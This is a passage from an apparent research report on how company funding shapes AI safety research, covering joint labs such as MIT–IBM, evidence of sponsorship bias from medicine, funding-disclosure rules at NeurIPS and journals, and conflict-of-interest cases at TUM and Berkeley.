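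An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found a similar concentration in 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% concerned better ways to train models with human feedback, 13% concerned robustness, and none was specifically about the safety of several AI systems interacting. Training with human feedback also makes a chatbot more helpful, so companies would have had reason to study it even if they had no interest in safety. The figures are now more than two years old, and company research has changed since.

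This is only indirect evidence about joint labs. Company scientists work on what their employer wants and usually need its permission to publish. In a joint lab, a professor proposes the project, a student has to get a thesis out of it, and the university's contract normally protects the right to publish. A joint lab might therefore support a study of bias that the company would never assign to its own staff, as the MIT–IBM lab did with housing credit.

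Strauss and colleagues' method counts the MIT–IBM lab's work as academic, because MIT is one of their six universities but IBM is not one of their five companies. If a paper has two authors from each, the method credits half of it to MIT and the rest to no one. The lab's work would therefore have slightly changed the figures for academia without affecting those for industry. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few papers with authors from both of their groups, which is another reason not to judge joint research by the companies' record.

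### Papers that companies and universities write together

Papers co-authored by companies and universities are closer to what a joint lab does. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examines author affiliations on 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. Of these, 1,919, or about 9%, had authors from both a company and an academic institution. The proportion rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 and then declined, much as industry funding did in Gnewuch and Ruas's data.

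About 80% of the joint papers had an academic first author. In AI the first author typically does most of the writing, so academics seem to have led most of this work. First authorship is weaker evidence that academics chose the topics, because a doctoral student can write a paper on a problem that a company suggested.

Yamauchi and Katsurai also tested whether joint papers differed in content from papers without company authors. They trained a language model to tell the two apart by their abstracts. Given equal numbers of each, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Given the real proportions, it did hardly better than a rule that labelled every paper as non-joint.

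They concluded that the content may not differ much. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that companies turn academic research into product development, but the test would probably miss the difference that matters most for trustworthy AI. A sponsor could greatly prefer papers on defending chatbots against faults to papers on finding those faults, without making joint papers easy to recognise, because the two kinds of abstract share most of their vocabulary. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually rare in work on how the platforms themselves behave.

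Most of these papers could have come from outside joint labs. A student who spends a summer at a company can produce a joint paper, as can two friends, one at a company and one at a university. The sample also leans towards China, which had eight of the ten most active academic institutions. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba were the most active companies, with 612 and 544 papers. IBM's absence from the top ten is odd, because it has many joint papers with MIT and Amazon made the list with only 21 papers. The MIT–IBM lab may have published mainly at other conferences, or the software may have missed some of IBM's affiliations.

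### What the MIT–IBM lab produced

The best evidence about the output of a single joint lab is MIT's tally for the MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab from 2017 to 2026. The lab ran 210 projects and published 1,500 papers, or about seven papers per project. It also produced 61 patent disclosures, in which researchers report an invention that might deserve a patent, or about one for every 25 papers. The lab published much more than it tried to patent, but the figures don't show whether any paper came out late or left something out.

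Dividing IBM's $240 million pledge by the number of papers and projects gives $160,000 for each of 1,500 papers, or about $1.1 million for each of 210 projects, but other reasonable calculations give very different figures.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| $240 million ÷ 1,500 papers | $160,000 per paper |
| $240 million ÷ 550 joint papers, by IBM's count | $436,000 per joint paper |
| $240 million ÷ 210 projects | $1.14 million per project |
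| $9.4 million a year for 8.6 years ÷ 1,500 papers | $54,000 per paper |

The last row uses actual spending instead of the pledge. MIT reported that the lab spent $9.4 million in the 2020–21 academic year, well under half of the $24 million a year implied by the pledge. At that rate, the lab would have spent about $81 million before its successor replaced it in April 2026. It may have spent more in other years, and MIT's figure probably leaves out much of what IBM paid for its own scientists and computers. The true cost of a paper could easily be anywhere between $54,000 and $160,000, or outside that range.

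The estimate of cost per project is even less reliable. Of the $9.4 million, $8.1 million went to research in MIT's departments, where about 100 projects were active that year, or roughly $81,000 per project. The successor lab expects budgets of $150,000 to $300,000 for a year's work. If each of the 210 projects had received $300,000 once, the total would have been $63 million, about a quarter of the pledge. Some projects ran for several years and cost more, but the pledge must also have paid for much besides project awards.

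Dividing the money by the number of papers also ignores everything else it bought. The lab supported more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers, which would come to $480,000 each if training them had been its only purpose. The same money paid for both the training and the papers, so neither figure is the actual cost of a paper or of training one person. The seven member companies had added $30 million by 2021. Some authors probably also had government grants, which the calculation does not include.

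Cost per paper is a poor basis for comparing a joint lab with a government grant. A grant that pays one student for a year and produces two papers will look far cheaper, partly because the university and other funders have already paid for the professor and the computers.

The number of papers is uncertain. In 2021, MIT counted 130 papers that MIT and IBM researchers had written together in the lab's first four years. IBM later gave a figure of more than 550. If both institutions counted in the same way, the rate rose from about 30 joint papers a year to nearly 90. For papers without authors from both institutions, the lab was more a funder than a partner.

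Neither MIT nor IBM has published the share of their joint lab's papers that concern robustness or trustworthy AI. In 2022, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab published a map of its research that included "Trusted AI" and "Robustness" among more than 20 themes but did not give the number of projects in each. The map listed 23 projects. Three clearly concern trustworthy AI: one on racial bias in housing credit, one on the privacy and fairness of synthetic data, and one on when an AI system should hand a decision to a person. A fourth, on adversarial learning, might also qualify, but the term can refer either to attacks on models or to an ordinary training method.

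Trustworthy AI accounts for 13% to 17% of the projects on the map. Of the 11 projects that the lab profiled in its 2023–24 report, three (27%) were about whether people can rely on AI. The lab chose these 11 for publicity, so they may be unrepresentative, and the classification is a matter of judgement. If 13% to 27% of the lab's papers were about trustworthy AI, it would have produced about 200 to 400 such papers in nearly nine years.

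Some of the work was directly useful to critics of AI systems. In 2020–21, an undergraduate supported by the lab looked for weaknesses that could make models that process computer code misbehave, and for ways to fix them. The tally does not show how many such projects examined IBM's own products.

### Whether sponsored studies favour the sponsor

Counts of papers and citations don't show what the papers conclude. Medicine has much better evidence on how industry funding relates to conclusions, because hundreds of trials test the same simple thing, whether a treatment works, and many are sponsored by a company that sells the treatment.

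Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined evidence from 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as the others to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product, and 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked.

The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results. A careful reader could catch an author who reports a result accurately but describes it too favorably. Bias in the results is harder to detect, because Cochrane found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. A company could still compare its drug with a weak alternative in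 a well-run trial. Joint labs raise a similar worry, since the sponsor may influence which questions researchers study more than what they find.

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Later studies are mostly consistent with its review. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The lower figure for mixed funding is of some interest for co-funded programmes, though it may also be easier to get public money for trials of less promising drugs, which could explain some of the difference.

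In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reported positive main outcomes in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the ratio of the two figures, 1.26, is almost exactly what Cochrane found for results. The hand surgery trials are therefore compatible with both Cochrane's estimate and no effect.

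The nearest equivalent in AI also comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. In four industry-funded studies, the software found 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in 11 other studies. But it correctly identified only 86% of patients without a fracture in the industry-funded studies, compared with 90% in the others.

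Suppose 1,000 patients have X-rays and 300 have a fracture. The software in the industry-funded studies would find 282 fractures and give 98 false alarms. In the other studies, it would find 267 and give 70. Whether finding 15 more fractures is worth 28 more false alarms depends on the hospital, so the industry-funded results are not simply more favourable. Husarek and colleagues did not test the difference statistically, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The studies also covered different products and patients.

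For some medical AI products, it would be hard to find enough independent studies for a comparison. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of AI products for analysing images of the eye, of which only 50 were independent of the manufacturer. The manufacturer had funded 14 studies, but 80 had an author who was employed by or otherwise affiliated with it, so a count by funder would have missed most of the manufacturers' involvement.

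These studies measure a product's accuracy, which is only part of what makes it trustworthy. No comparable review seems to exist for research on the robustness, fairness or safety of general AI models. The ratio of 1.34 is a good reason to look for bias in sponsored AI research, but not an estimate of its size, because AI papers seldom test one product against a standard treatment. A paper that reports a serious flaw can also help both the author's career and the sponsor's engineers.

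### The comparison nobody has made

No published dataset appears to compare joint labs with government grants or philanthropy on safety research. Gnewuch and Ruas recorded funders, Strauss and colleagues recorded safety topics, and Yamauchi and Katsurai recorded neither. None of these studies recorded both or identified which papers came from joint labs, so combining their results would not make the comparison possible.

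An outsider could build much of the missing dataset without a sponsor's permission. Many papers from the MIT–IBM lab probably name it in their acknowledgements, which Scopus already collects. A researcher could match each of the lab's safety papers with papers from the same year and field that were funded only by government or only by philanthropies. Readers who did not know who funded each paper could then judge what it studied and whether its conclusions were good or bad for the company whose system it tested.

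Papers with several funders would complicate the study, and it would miss unpublished work. Suppose that 50% of independently funded papers and 67% of joint-lab papers reached conclusions that suited the company, the same gap as in the example from medicine. The researcher would need about 130 papers from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap with the usual statistical test. The MIT–IBM lab has probably produced that many papers on trustworthy AI, but far fewer are likely to have tested an IBM product, so the study would need papers from several joint labs.

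## What funding disclosures show and miss

A study that matched joint-lab papers with independently funded ones would have to rely on authors' funding disclosures, which often omit company money. Other records fill some of the gaps, but none covers all of a researcher's ties to industry.

### Where the information comes from

| Source | What it must contain | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements | Whatever the journal, conference or funder requires | Usually nobody |
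| Competing-interest statements | Ties from a set period before the paper | Editors may ask questions but seldom verify the answers |
| CVs and personal websites | Nothing in particular | Usually nobody |
| Company award lists | Whatever the company chooses to announce | The company |
| Public-records requests | Existing documents from a public university, minus legal exemptions | The university, then an appeals body or a court |
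| US reports of foreign gifts and contracts | Gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year from one foreign source | The US Department of Education |

Acknowledgements cover funding for the work in the paper, while a competing-interest statement also covers other ties that could influence the authors, such as consulting fees. Before journals began to require these statements, scientists reported outside interests to a university administrator, if to anyone. Those who failed to report faced no sanctions, according to a history from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP).

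Journals also differ in how far back authors' disclosures must go. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the period is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. A professor who submitted a paper in December 2026 would have to declare a Meta grant that ended in June 2022 to *Science*, but not to the other two journals.

Company award lists can reveal funding that authors don't disclose. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reported that Meta's research blog listed more than a thousand people who had received awards or fellowships. OpenAlex, a free database of academic papers, contained only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap suggests that some funding went undisclosed, but it doesn't give a rate of non-disclosure, because it compares people with papers, and a recipient may write several relevant papers or none.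 The list also covered only open competitions, so it would omit grants that Meta arranged directly with a professor.

Anyone can use public-records laws to request the sponsorship contract itself from public universities such as Berkeley and Illinois, though the university may withhold trade secrets. These laws generally do not cover MIT and Stanford, which are private. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act covers Imperial, with exemptions for commercial interests. A request works best when the person making it already knows which agreement to ask for.

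The American reports on foreign money are of little use for most of the joint labs described so far, because the company involved, IBM, is American. They could cover large payments from Samsung to Berkeley's Open Research Commons, or Huawei's funding at Berkeley. The reports list payments rather than papers, so a reader would still have to work out which research the money supported.

### The rule at NeurIPS

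The AI conference NeurIPS requires authors, under its *Funding Transparency Statement*, to disclose both direct funding and other financial ties in the final version of an accepted paper. They must list any outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including computing hardware, cloud services and help with data or programming. They must also list financial relationships with any organisation broadly relevant to the work, such as part-time jobs, lecture fees and travel support, however small the sum. NeurIPS does not count acknowledgements towards its nine-page limit for 2026, so these disclosures don't reduce the space for the paper itself.

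Suppose the doctoral student who found a flaw in the sponsor's model publishes the paper at NeurIPS with a supervisor and one of the sponsor's scientists. The student's stipend and the sponsor's cloud credits both belong in the list of funding. A lecture fee Google paid the supervisor two years earlier belongs among the competing interests, but consulting work that ended four years earlier does not. The scientist does not have to declare a salary from the sponsor, because the company's name already appears under the paper's title.

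Such a disclosure would tell a reader a good deal, but authors don't have to give amounts, so a sponsor that paid $500 looks the same as one that paid $5 million. They also don't have to mention that the sponsor had 30 days to review the manuscript, or that the supervisor was waiting to hear about another year's funding. The rule's examples don't include access to an unreleased model, but the rule covers support for "any aspect of the submitted work", which is probably broad enough to include it.

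Reviewers never see the funding statement, because authors write it after acceptance. This delay makes sense because NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, and a list of sponsors could reveal who they are.

The rule does not name anyone to check the answers or set a penalty for leaving something out. NeurIPS has a fuller procedure for conflicts in peer review. Its *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 treats relatives, doctoral advisers and co-authors from the past three years as personal conflicts. If the organisers doubt a conflict that a researcher declared privately, they can ask a committee to look into it. That procedure covers who may review whose paper, and an undeclared company grant would not trigger it.

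Even an unchecked disclosure rule improves on what came before. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reports a search of 10,772 papers from NeurIPS and two other leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Only three contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, although 15% to 20% of the papers written only by academics included thanks to a company. The search would have missed a statement headed "competing interests", so the true number may be somewhat higher. NeurIPS was asking nearly the same disclosure questions in 2020 as it does now, but nobody seems to have published an audit of the answers.

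### Missing ties in social media research

The best evidence on how much authors leave out comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They used OpenAlex and the companies' own award announcements to identify the years in which each author had worked for, received money from or published with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources. They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if at least one author's connection fell within the period that the journal's rules covered.

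| Sign of a tie to industry | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is an author | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A reader can identify a tie somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public data reveal a disclosable tie | 49% |

A careful reader could have spotted a tie in about 59 papers, while public data revealed ties in about 145. A statement of no competing interests appeared in 227 papers, but about 95 of these (42%) had a disclosable tie. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

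The broad definition of a tie explains only part of the gap in disclosure. The most common tie was past collaboration, and an author who had once written a paper with a Google employee would count as having a tie when writing about Facebook. Some researchers would sincerely not consider this a competing interest. But the mix of collaboration, funding and employment was about the same whether or not a paper revealed a tie, so authors seem to have left out funding about as readily as collaboration.

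Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but half of the papers did, because a paper counts if even one of its authors has a tie. If each of three authors has a 21% chance of a tie, the paper has a 51% chance of at least one (1 − 0.79³). Bak-Coleman and colleagues also counted the years in which each company had funded or collaborated with each author, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors who wrote six or more of the papers almost always had a tie. The data don't show whether this is because companies seek out prominent researchers or because their support helps researchers become prominent.

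Of the 80 academics who edited papers in the sample, 34% had a tie to one of the companies. These editors handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. None of the published papers mentioned the tie, though the editors may have told the journals privately. Editors with industry ties also handled papers by their own recent co-authors, which other editors never did, but this happened with only about six papers (11% of cases).

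Journals rarely name reviewers, but among 82 named reviewers, about 30% had ties recent enough to disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used this figure to estimate that 80% of papers had a tie at some stage, from writing to review. A rough calculation gives a similar result. They counted 194 papers that had an author or editor with a tie. If each of the other 101 papers had two reviewers, each with a 30% chance of a tie, about half of those papers would have at least one reviewer with a tie, bringing the total to 83% of all papers. The 80% estimate is the least certain figure in the study because reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

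Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers into five topics by the sources they cited. Industry ties were about as common as expected in work on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were more common in work on how misinformation spreads, which often tested whether people would share false headlines, and scarce in work on how platforms operate. A company might prefer research that attributes the problem to its users, but the pattern would look the same whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported those who already studied users.

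### How much public data reveals

Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked how many of the years of company funding listed on editors' CVs also appeared in published acknowledgements or company award lists. Only 14% did, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 25%. Meta and Google accounted for most of the missing years, even though both announce some of their awards.

The 49% is probably too low, but nobody can tell by how much. The 14% refers to years of funding, while a paper needs only one tie to count, so it doesn't follow that the true share of papers with ties is seven times as high. An editor with ten funded years, two of which appeared in public data, might already have been counted. CVs are also incomplete, since researchers often leave out shares and consulting work.

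Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not release their data, on the grounds that it would identify the people in it. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the individual ties and must take the study's findings about undisclosed ties partly on trust.

Their own declaration is unusually full. It includes hotel stays that Google and Meta paid for at two conferences, which most authors would probably have left out. It also lists a paid talk at Amazon, and Microsoft's funding and cloud credits for a centre where two of them work.

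### Why the figures don't apply to AI safety

None of these percentages measures research on AI safety or the output of joint labs. Social media researchers depend on a few platforms for data, whereas many robustness studies need only an open-weight model. The four companies in the study did not include IBM, OpenAI or Anthropic. The papers it examined came from prestigious general journals, while AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have different rules.

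Some of these differences suggest that disclosure is better in joint labs. A paper from the MIT–IBM lab often lists an IBM author, which makes the company's involvement visible, and the lab has reason to want credit in the acknowledgements. But industry ties of some kind may be even more common in AI than in social media research. The findings are a good reason to distrust a blank disclosure statement on an AI paper, but they don't measure how often AI papers leave ties out.

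### Two counts in computer science

Bosten and Kleinberg looked at AI researchers directly, but used a much narrower definition. They counted a paper on language technology as having a conflict of interest if it had an author at a for-profit company. By this measure, more than a third of the papers in 2024 had a conflict. From 2000 onward, the share was highest at EMNLP (35%) and lowest at workshops (18%).

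Bosten and Kleinberg reasoned that a conflict of interest exists when someone whose job calls for impartial judgement also has an interest that tends to interfere with it. A person can have a conflict without acting on it, and Bosten and Kleinberg did not claim the papers were biased.

Counting by affiliation captures only ties that readers can already see, so this measure can't show how much goes undisclosed. The study's "one in three" and Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 49% measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

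*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined industry funding that author lists don't show. It used the personal websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to record whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including IBM and OpenAI.

| Group | Had company funding | Had none listed | Unknown | Share of those known | Share of everyone |
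|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Authors of at least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

People often quote the 52% and 58% without the denominators. If none of the professors whose funding is unknown had company funding, the share for all professors would be 29%, and if all of them did, it would be 73%. The gap between 52% and 58% also means very little, because it is about two people out of 33. At MIT, the funding of five of the nine ethics authors was unknown.

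Abdalla and Abdalla also used a wider measure that added past employment and company support during graduate study. On that measure, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with enough information had a financial link to one of the companies. But it would count even an internship from 20 years ago, which few journals would expect an author to disclose.

Abdalla and Abdalla's study is now mainly of historical interest. Its count of ethics papers ends in April 2020, before companies sold chatbots to the public and spending on AI reached its present scale. The study also covered four elite universities, which attract more company money than most.

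### Proposals for reform

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* proposed that journals audit past papers for undisclosed ties and remind authors, reviewers and editors several times during publication to declare theirs. Journals would treat a failure to disclose like any other breach of publishing ethics, and could retract an author's paper or stop using a reviewer. The article also suggested a database of competing interests that many journals could share, partly to prevent honest mistakes.

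The shared database looks like the most useful of these ideas. A researcher would enter a grant once, and each journal could apply its own time limit. Editors could also notice when an author declared a grant at one journal and forgot it at the next. But the database would contain only what researchers entered unless somebody compared it with company or university records.

Retraction is harder to defend as a general penalty. Applied to the social media papers whose authors wrongly declared no interests, it would have removed about 95 of the 295 papers, and many of those 95 are presumably correct. Bak-Coleman and colleagues instead suggested correcting existing papers and having independent authors state explicitly that they had not been funded by, collaborated with or worked for any relevant company. Such a specific statement is harder to sign carelessly than the usual declaration of no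 interests.

In July 2026, Craig Callender and Cailin O'Connor, philosophers of science at the University of California, organised an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of conflicts of interest. O'Connor had also worked on both of Bak-Coleman's papers, so the letter is not an independent endorsement of their proposals. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quoted O'Connor on how links between industry and philosophy had grown over the previous five years. O'Connor and Callender (2026) wrote in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that technology companies were supporting AI ethics through labs, fellowships and consulting, while the discipline had almost no norms for disclosing this support. Some journals, such as Philosophy of Science, already require a declaration of competing interests.

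The letter covers more kinds of tie than NeurIPS does. The extract in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) lists jobs, grants and investments among the financial ties. The non-financial ones include unpaid consulting, close personal relationships with company employees, and "in-kind access to data or models". Such access would be especially valuable for research on trustworthy AI.

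According to the Chinese news report *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (许, 2026), the letter had more than 200 signatures by 12 July. The signatories proposed that journals give authors a standard checklist and publish the answers with each paper. They also asked journals to add disclosures to published papers, and to correct or retract papers whose authors had failed to disclose industry ties.

### Objections

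Some of the objections were practical. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, replied to O'Connor and Callender that it would be hard to reconstruct who had paid for 20 years of conference trips. A time limit such as NeurIPS's would solve most of that problem. Lin also asked whether the rule should cover reviewers and editors, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues' findings are a strong argument that it should.

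In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, on the Open Questions Blog, the philosopher Victor Kumar accepted the case for disclosure but thought the letter went too far on personal relationships, old papers and retraction. He also argued that AI companies are not the main source of bias in AI ethics. He said that most work in the field is critical of AI, partly because critical papers are easier to publish, and that foundations also influence what academics study. In his view, a few enthusiasts funded by companies make the literature more balanced. Callender replied that tobacco companies had paid for only a minority of the research on smoking and still did great damage. Both points may be right. Disclosure rules that cover foundations as well as companies, as NeurIPS's do, would address part of Kumar's objection.

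A more basic objection is that a funding tie does not show that a result is wrong. Kumar made this point about philosophy, where a grant from Anthropic cannot make a sound argument unsound. It also applies to experiments: if the student's strings of odd characters defeat the sponsor's model when anyone types them in, it hardly matters who paid the student. Readers should also worry less about a sponsor's money when the paper reports a fault in the sponsor's own product.

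But readers can't rerun every experiment. Suppose a sponsored paper compares five companies' models and finds the sponsor's the most reliable. The scores may be accurate, but the authors chose which tests to include and may not have mentioned those they dropped. The funding disclosure gives readers a reason to look for an independent comparison before believing the ranking.

Disclosure may also fail to correct bias, or even add to it. Hagendorff and Meding described research by Cain and colleagues in which people did not discount biased advice enough after learning about the adviser's conflict of interest, and sometimes trusted the adviser more. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict could also feel freer to exaggerate. Williams reported in The Scientist that the editors of *PLoS Medicine* gave a similar warning and added that disclosure does not remove the conflict. Hagendorff and Meding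 still thought that authors should disclose.

Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to go further and end or severely restrict financial relationships between companies and the academics who study them. The philosophers' letter did not ask for this. In the comments on O'Connor and Callender's article, Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether they also wanted journals to refuse industry-funded papers. Callender replied that they were "just advocating for transparency, not disassociation", but personally thought disassociation was warranted in some special cases, such as tobacco and public health. A complete separation would rule out some research on trustworthy AI, because it requires access to a company's models or records. Abdalla and Abdalla recognised this difficulty and hoped legislation could force companies to give independent researchers that access.

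Funding disclosures may be most useful to people who compare them across many papers. O'Connor and Callender worry chiefly that companies will support the topics that suit them, which a statement in one paper cannot reveal. Someone who collects the statements from hundreds of papers can see which topics companies fund and which they do not, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media. For that purpose, a standard machine-readable form would be more useful than a longer list of ties in each author's own words.

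## Documented conflict-of-interest cases

A funding statement names the sponsor but doesn't show whether the sponsor has the power to stop paying, approve the director or cut off the data. Such powers usually come to light through a dispute. Five disputes have left a useful public record. One involves the Technical University of Munich (TUM), two involve corporate funding at Berkeley, one involves a project at New York University (NYU), and one involves a group of academics who studied the 2020 American election with Meta.

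None of the five cases involved a joint lab. Facebook funded an institute that TUM ran, and Huawei paid for separate research projects at Berkeley. The NYU researchers studied Facebook without its cooperation. The election studies brought together company and university staff, but only for one temporary project. The agreement between Novartis and a Berkeley department came closest to a joint lab, since it lasted five years and gave the company seats on the committee that distributed the money. The cases are therefore evidence about industry support in general, though a joint lab could give its sponsor most of the same powers.

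### Facebook and the Munich ethics institute

In January 2019, Facebook announced $7.5 million (about €6.5 million) over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Christoph Lütge, the university's professor of business ethics, would lead research on safety, privacy, fairness and transparency. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela) describes the institute as independent, but says Facebook would help offer "an industry perspective on academic research proposals" and might share tools and expertise on problems such as algorithmic bias.

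Critics doubted that the institute could study its own funder freely. Julia Powles, who teaches technology law at the University of Western Australia, told the New Statesman that some of the most challenging ethical problems in AI were "directly with Facebook". The magazine also noted that a Google-funded think tank in Washington had parted with a team of researchers in 2017 after a senior staff member praised a European fine against Google.

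Others worried more about what Facebook would gain from the institute's reputation. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology warned of "ethics washing", in which companies try to avoid regulation by claiming to act ethically. She said she knew too little about the Munich institute to judge whether this applied to it. *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, called the funding a successful marketing measure for Facebook. Lütge did not mind if the company's reputation benefited, as long as the research also made algorithms fairer or safer.

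The university and its partners insisted the money was unconditional. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence called it a "financial gift" that came "without further specifications". When the institute opened, EuroTech Universities, an alliance that includes TUM, described the donation as "not subject to any conditions or expectations". Lütge told Times Higher Education that there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute was "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked. He said he would not have taken it otherwise. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he said the institute had "no obligations whatsoever towards Facebook" and that nobody from the company would sit on its advisory board.

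In February 2019, the German federal government told politicians who had asked about TU München's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence that it had no information about the institute's aims or its agreement with Facebook (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019). It nonetheless maintained that company funding did not call the independence of research into question, and left the safeguards to the universities.

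Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, then asked the state government for the contract's wording. The science ministry replied that it did not have the exact text (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). It also wrote that universities could accept company money only if the company had no influence on the content of research, that TUM met this condition, and that any influence by Facebook was "ausgeschlossen" (ruled out). The ministry relied on the university's statements, the planned advisory board, and TUM's codes of conduct for research and fundraising.

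The ministry may have been right, but it could not have known without reading the contract. A contract can give a sponsor influence in ways that a code of conduct doesn't cover.

The university kept the contract confidential, but the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, reported some of its terms. Facebook could stop paying at any time after the first instalment, and Lütge had to lead the institute unless Facebook approved someone else.

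These terms are hard to reconcile with a donation free of any conditions, because the university could not replace the director without asking Facebook. They don't contradict Lütge's statement that he could choose the research. Facebook would also have had considerable leverage over the budget. If it paid in five equal instalments of $1.5 million, it could have withheld $6 million, or 80% of the total, without breaking its promise.

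Facebook's right to stop paying also weakens one of Lütge's arguments. He planned to hire doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts instead of creating permanent professorships, so that the institute would be under less pressure to win further funding and therefore to avoid antagonising Facebook. That works if all five years of funding are guaranteed, but if Facebook can stop paying, a student who starts a doctorate in the second year depends on its goodwill in the third and fourth.

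There is no public evidence that Facebook used either power, or that anyone at the institute changed or withheld a finding. In November 2026, well after the original five years should have ended, the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence's *Psyche.AI* page listed current projects and hubs on subjects such as finance and defence, so the institute must have found the other backers Lütge was looking for in 2019 or kept Facebook's support. The case against the arrangement rests on its reported terms and on the secrecy. TUM could have settled much of the argument in 2019 by publishing the terms.

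### Huawei's grants to Berkeley

The Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei began funding research projects at Berkeley in 2013. By 2019 it had given more than $7 million, according to documents described in The Information's *Huawei Boosted Research Spending at Berkeley Before Sanctions, Documents Show* (2019). The university also had ties with Futurewei Technologies, Huawei's research subsidiary in Silicon Valley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major U.S. research universities are cutting ties with Chinese telecom giant Huawei* (2019).

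Concerns about Huawei's funding of research at Berkeley were mainly about national security and the company's conduct, and only secondarily about biased research. In January 2019, American prosecutors charged Huawei with bank fraud, theft of trade secrets and breaking sanctions against Iran. Berkeley announced that month that it would take no Huawei money for new projects but would continue to accept it under existing grants.

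The documents show that Berkeley accepted nearly $1.5 million from Huawei through four grants in February and March 2019. That was about a fifth of the $7 million Huawei had given since 2013, and more than the average of about $1.2 million a year over that period. Berkeley stopped accepting payments under existing grants in May, after the Commerce Department imposed sanctions on Huawei.

The dates of the payments don't establish why they were made. Berkeley and Huawei may have rushed the money through before the cutoff, but a university can also receive several routine payments in the same quarter, and money for projects already under way would have been consistent with Berkeley's announcement.

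Universities disagreed about what to do. Illinois halted new research funded by Huawei. Cornell reviewed its safeguards and added no restrictions. In 2017 it had reported a $3.9 million contract from Huawei's investment arm, its largest award from a foreign source that year. Stanford imposed a moratorium, but some professors questioned both the policy and how administrators had explained it. Dropping a sponsor, even for good reasons, can also leave students short of money. The Stanford Daily's *Faculty question moratorium on Huawei research funding as U.S.-China tensions intensify* reported that much of the money supported graduate students through industrial affiliates programmes, which companies pay to join.

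Nobody has identified a Berkeley paper that Huawei altered or blocked, so the main question about its Huawei funding is how quickly a university should leave a sponsor.

Fortune (2024) reported that Huawei had secretly funded a research competition run by the foundation of Optica, a professional society for scientists who study light. Participants included researchers at American universities that had banned work with Huawei. The foundation did not have to name Huawei as the funder, and the existence of their agreement was confidential. A winner who did not know where the prize money came from could in good faith sign an incorrect funding statement. The checks for undeclared ties that Bak-Coleman and colleagues ran would also have missed the money, because it appeared on no CV or company award list.

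### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

In the NYU case, Facebook, not the researchers, had the conflict of interest, because it controlled the accounts and data access they used to study it.

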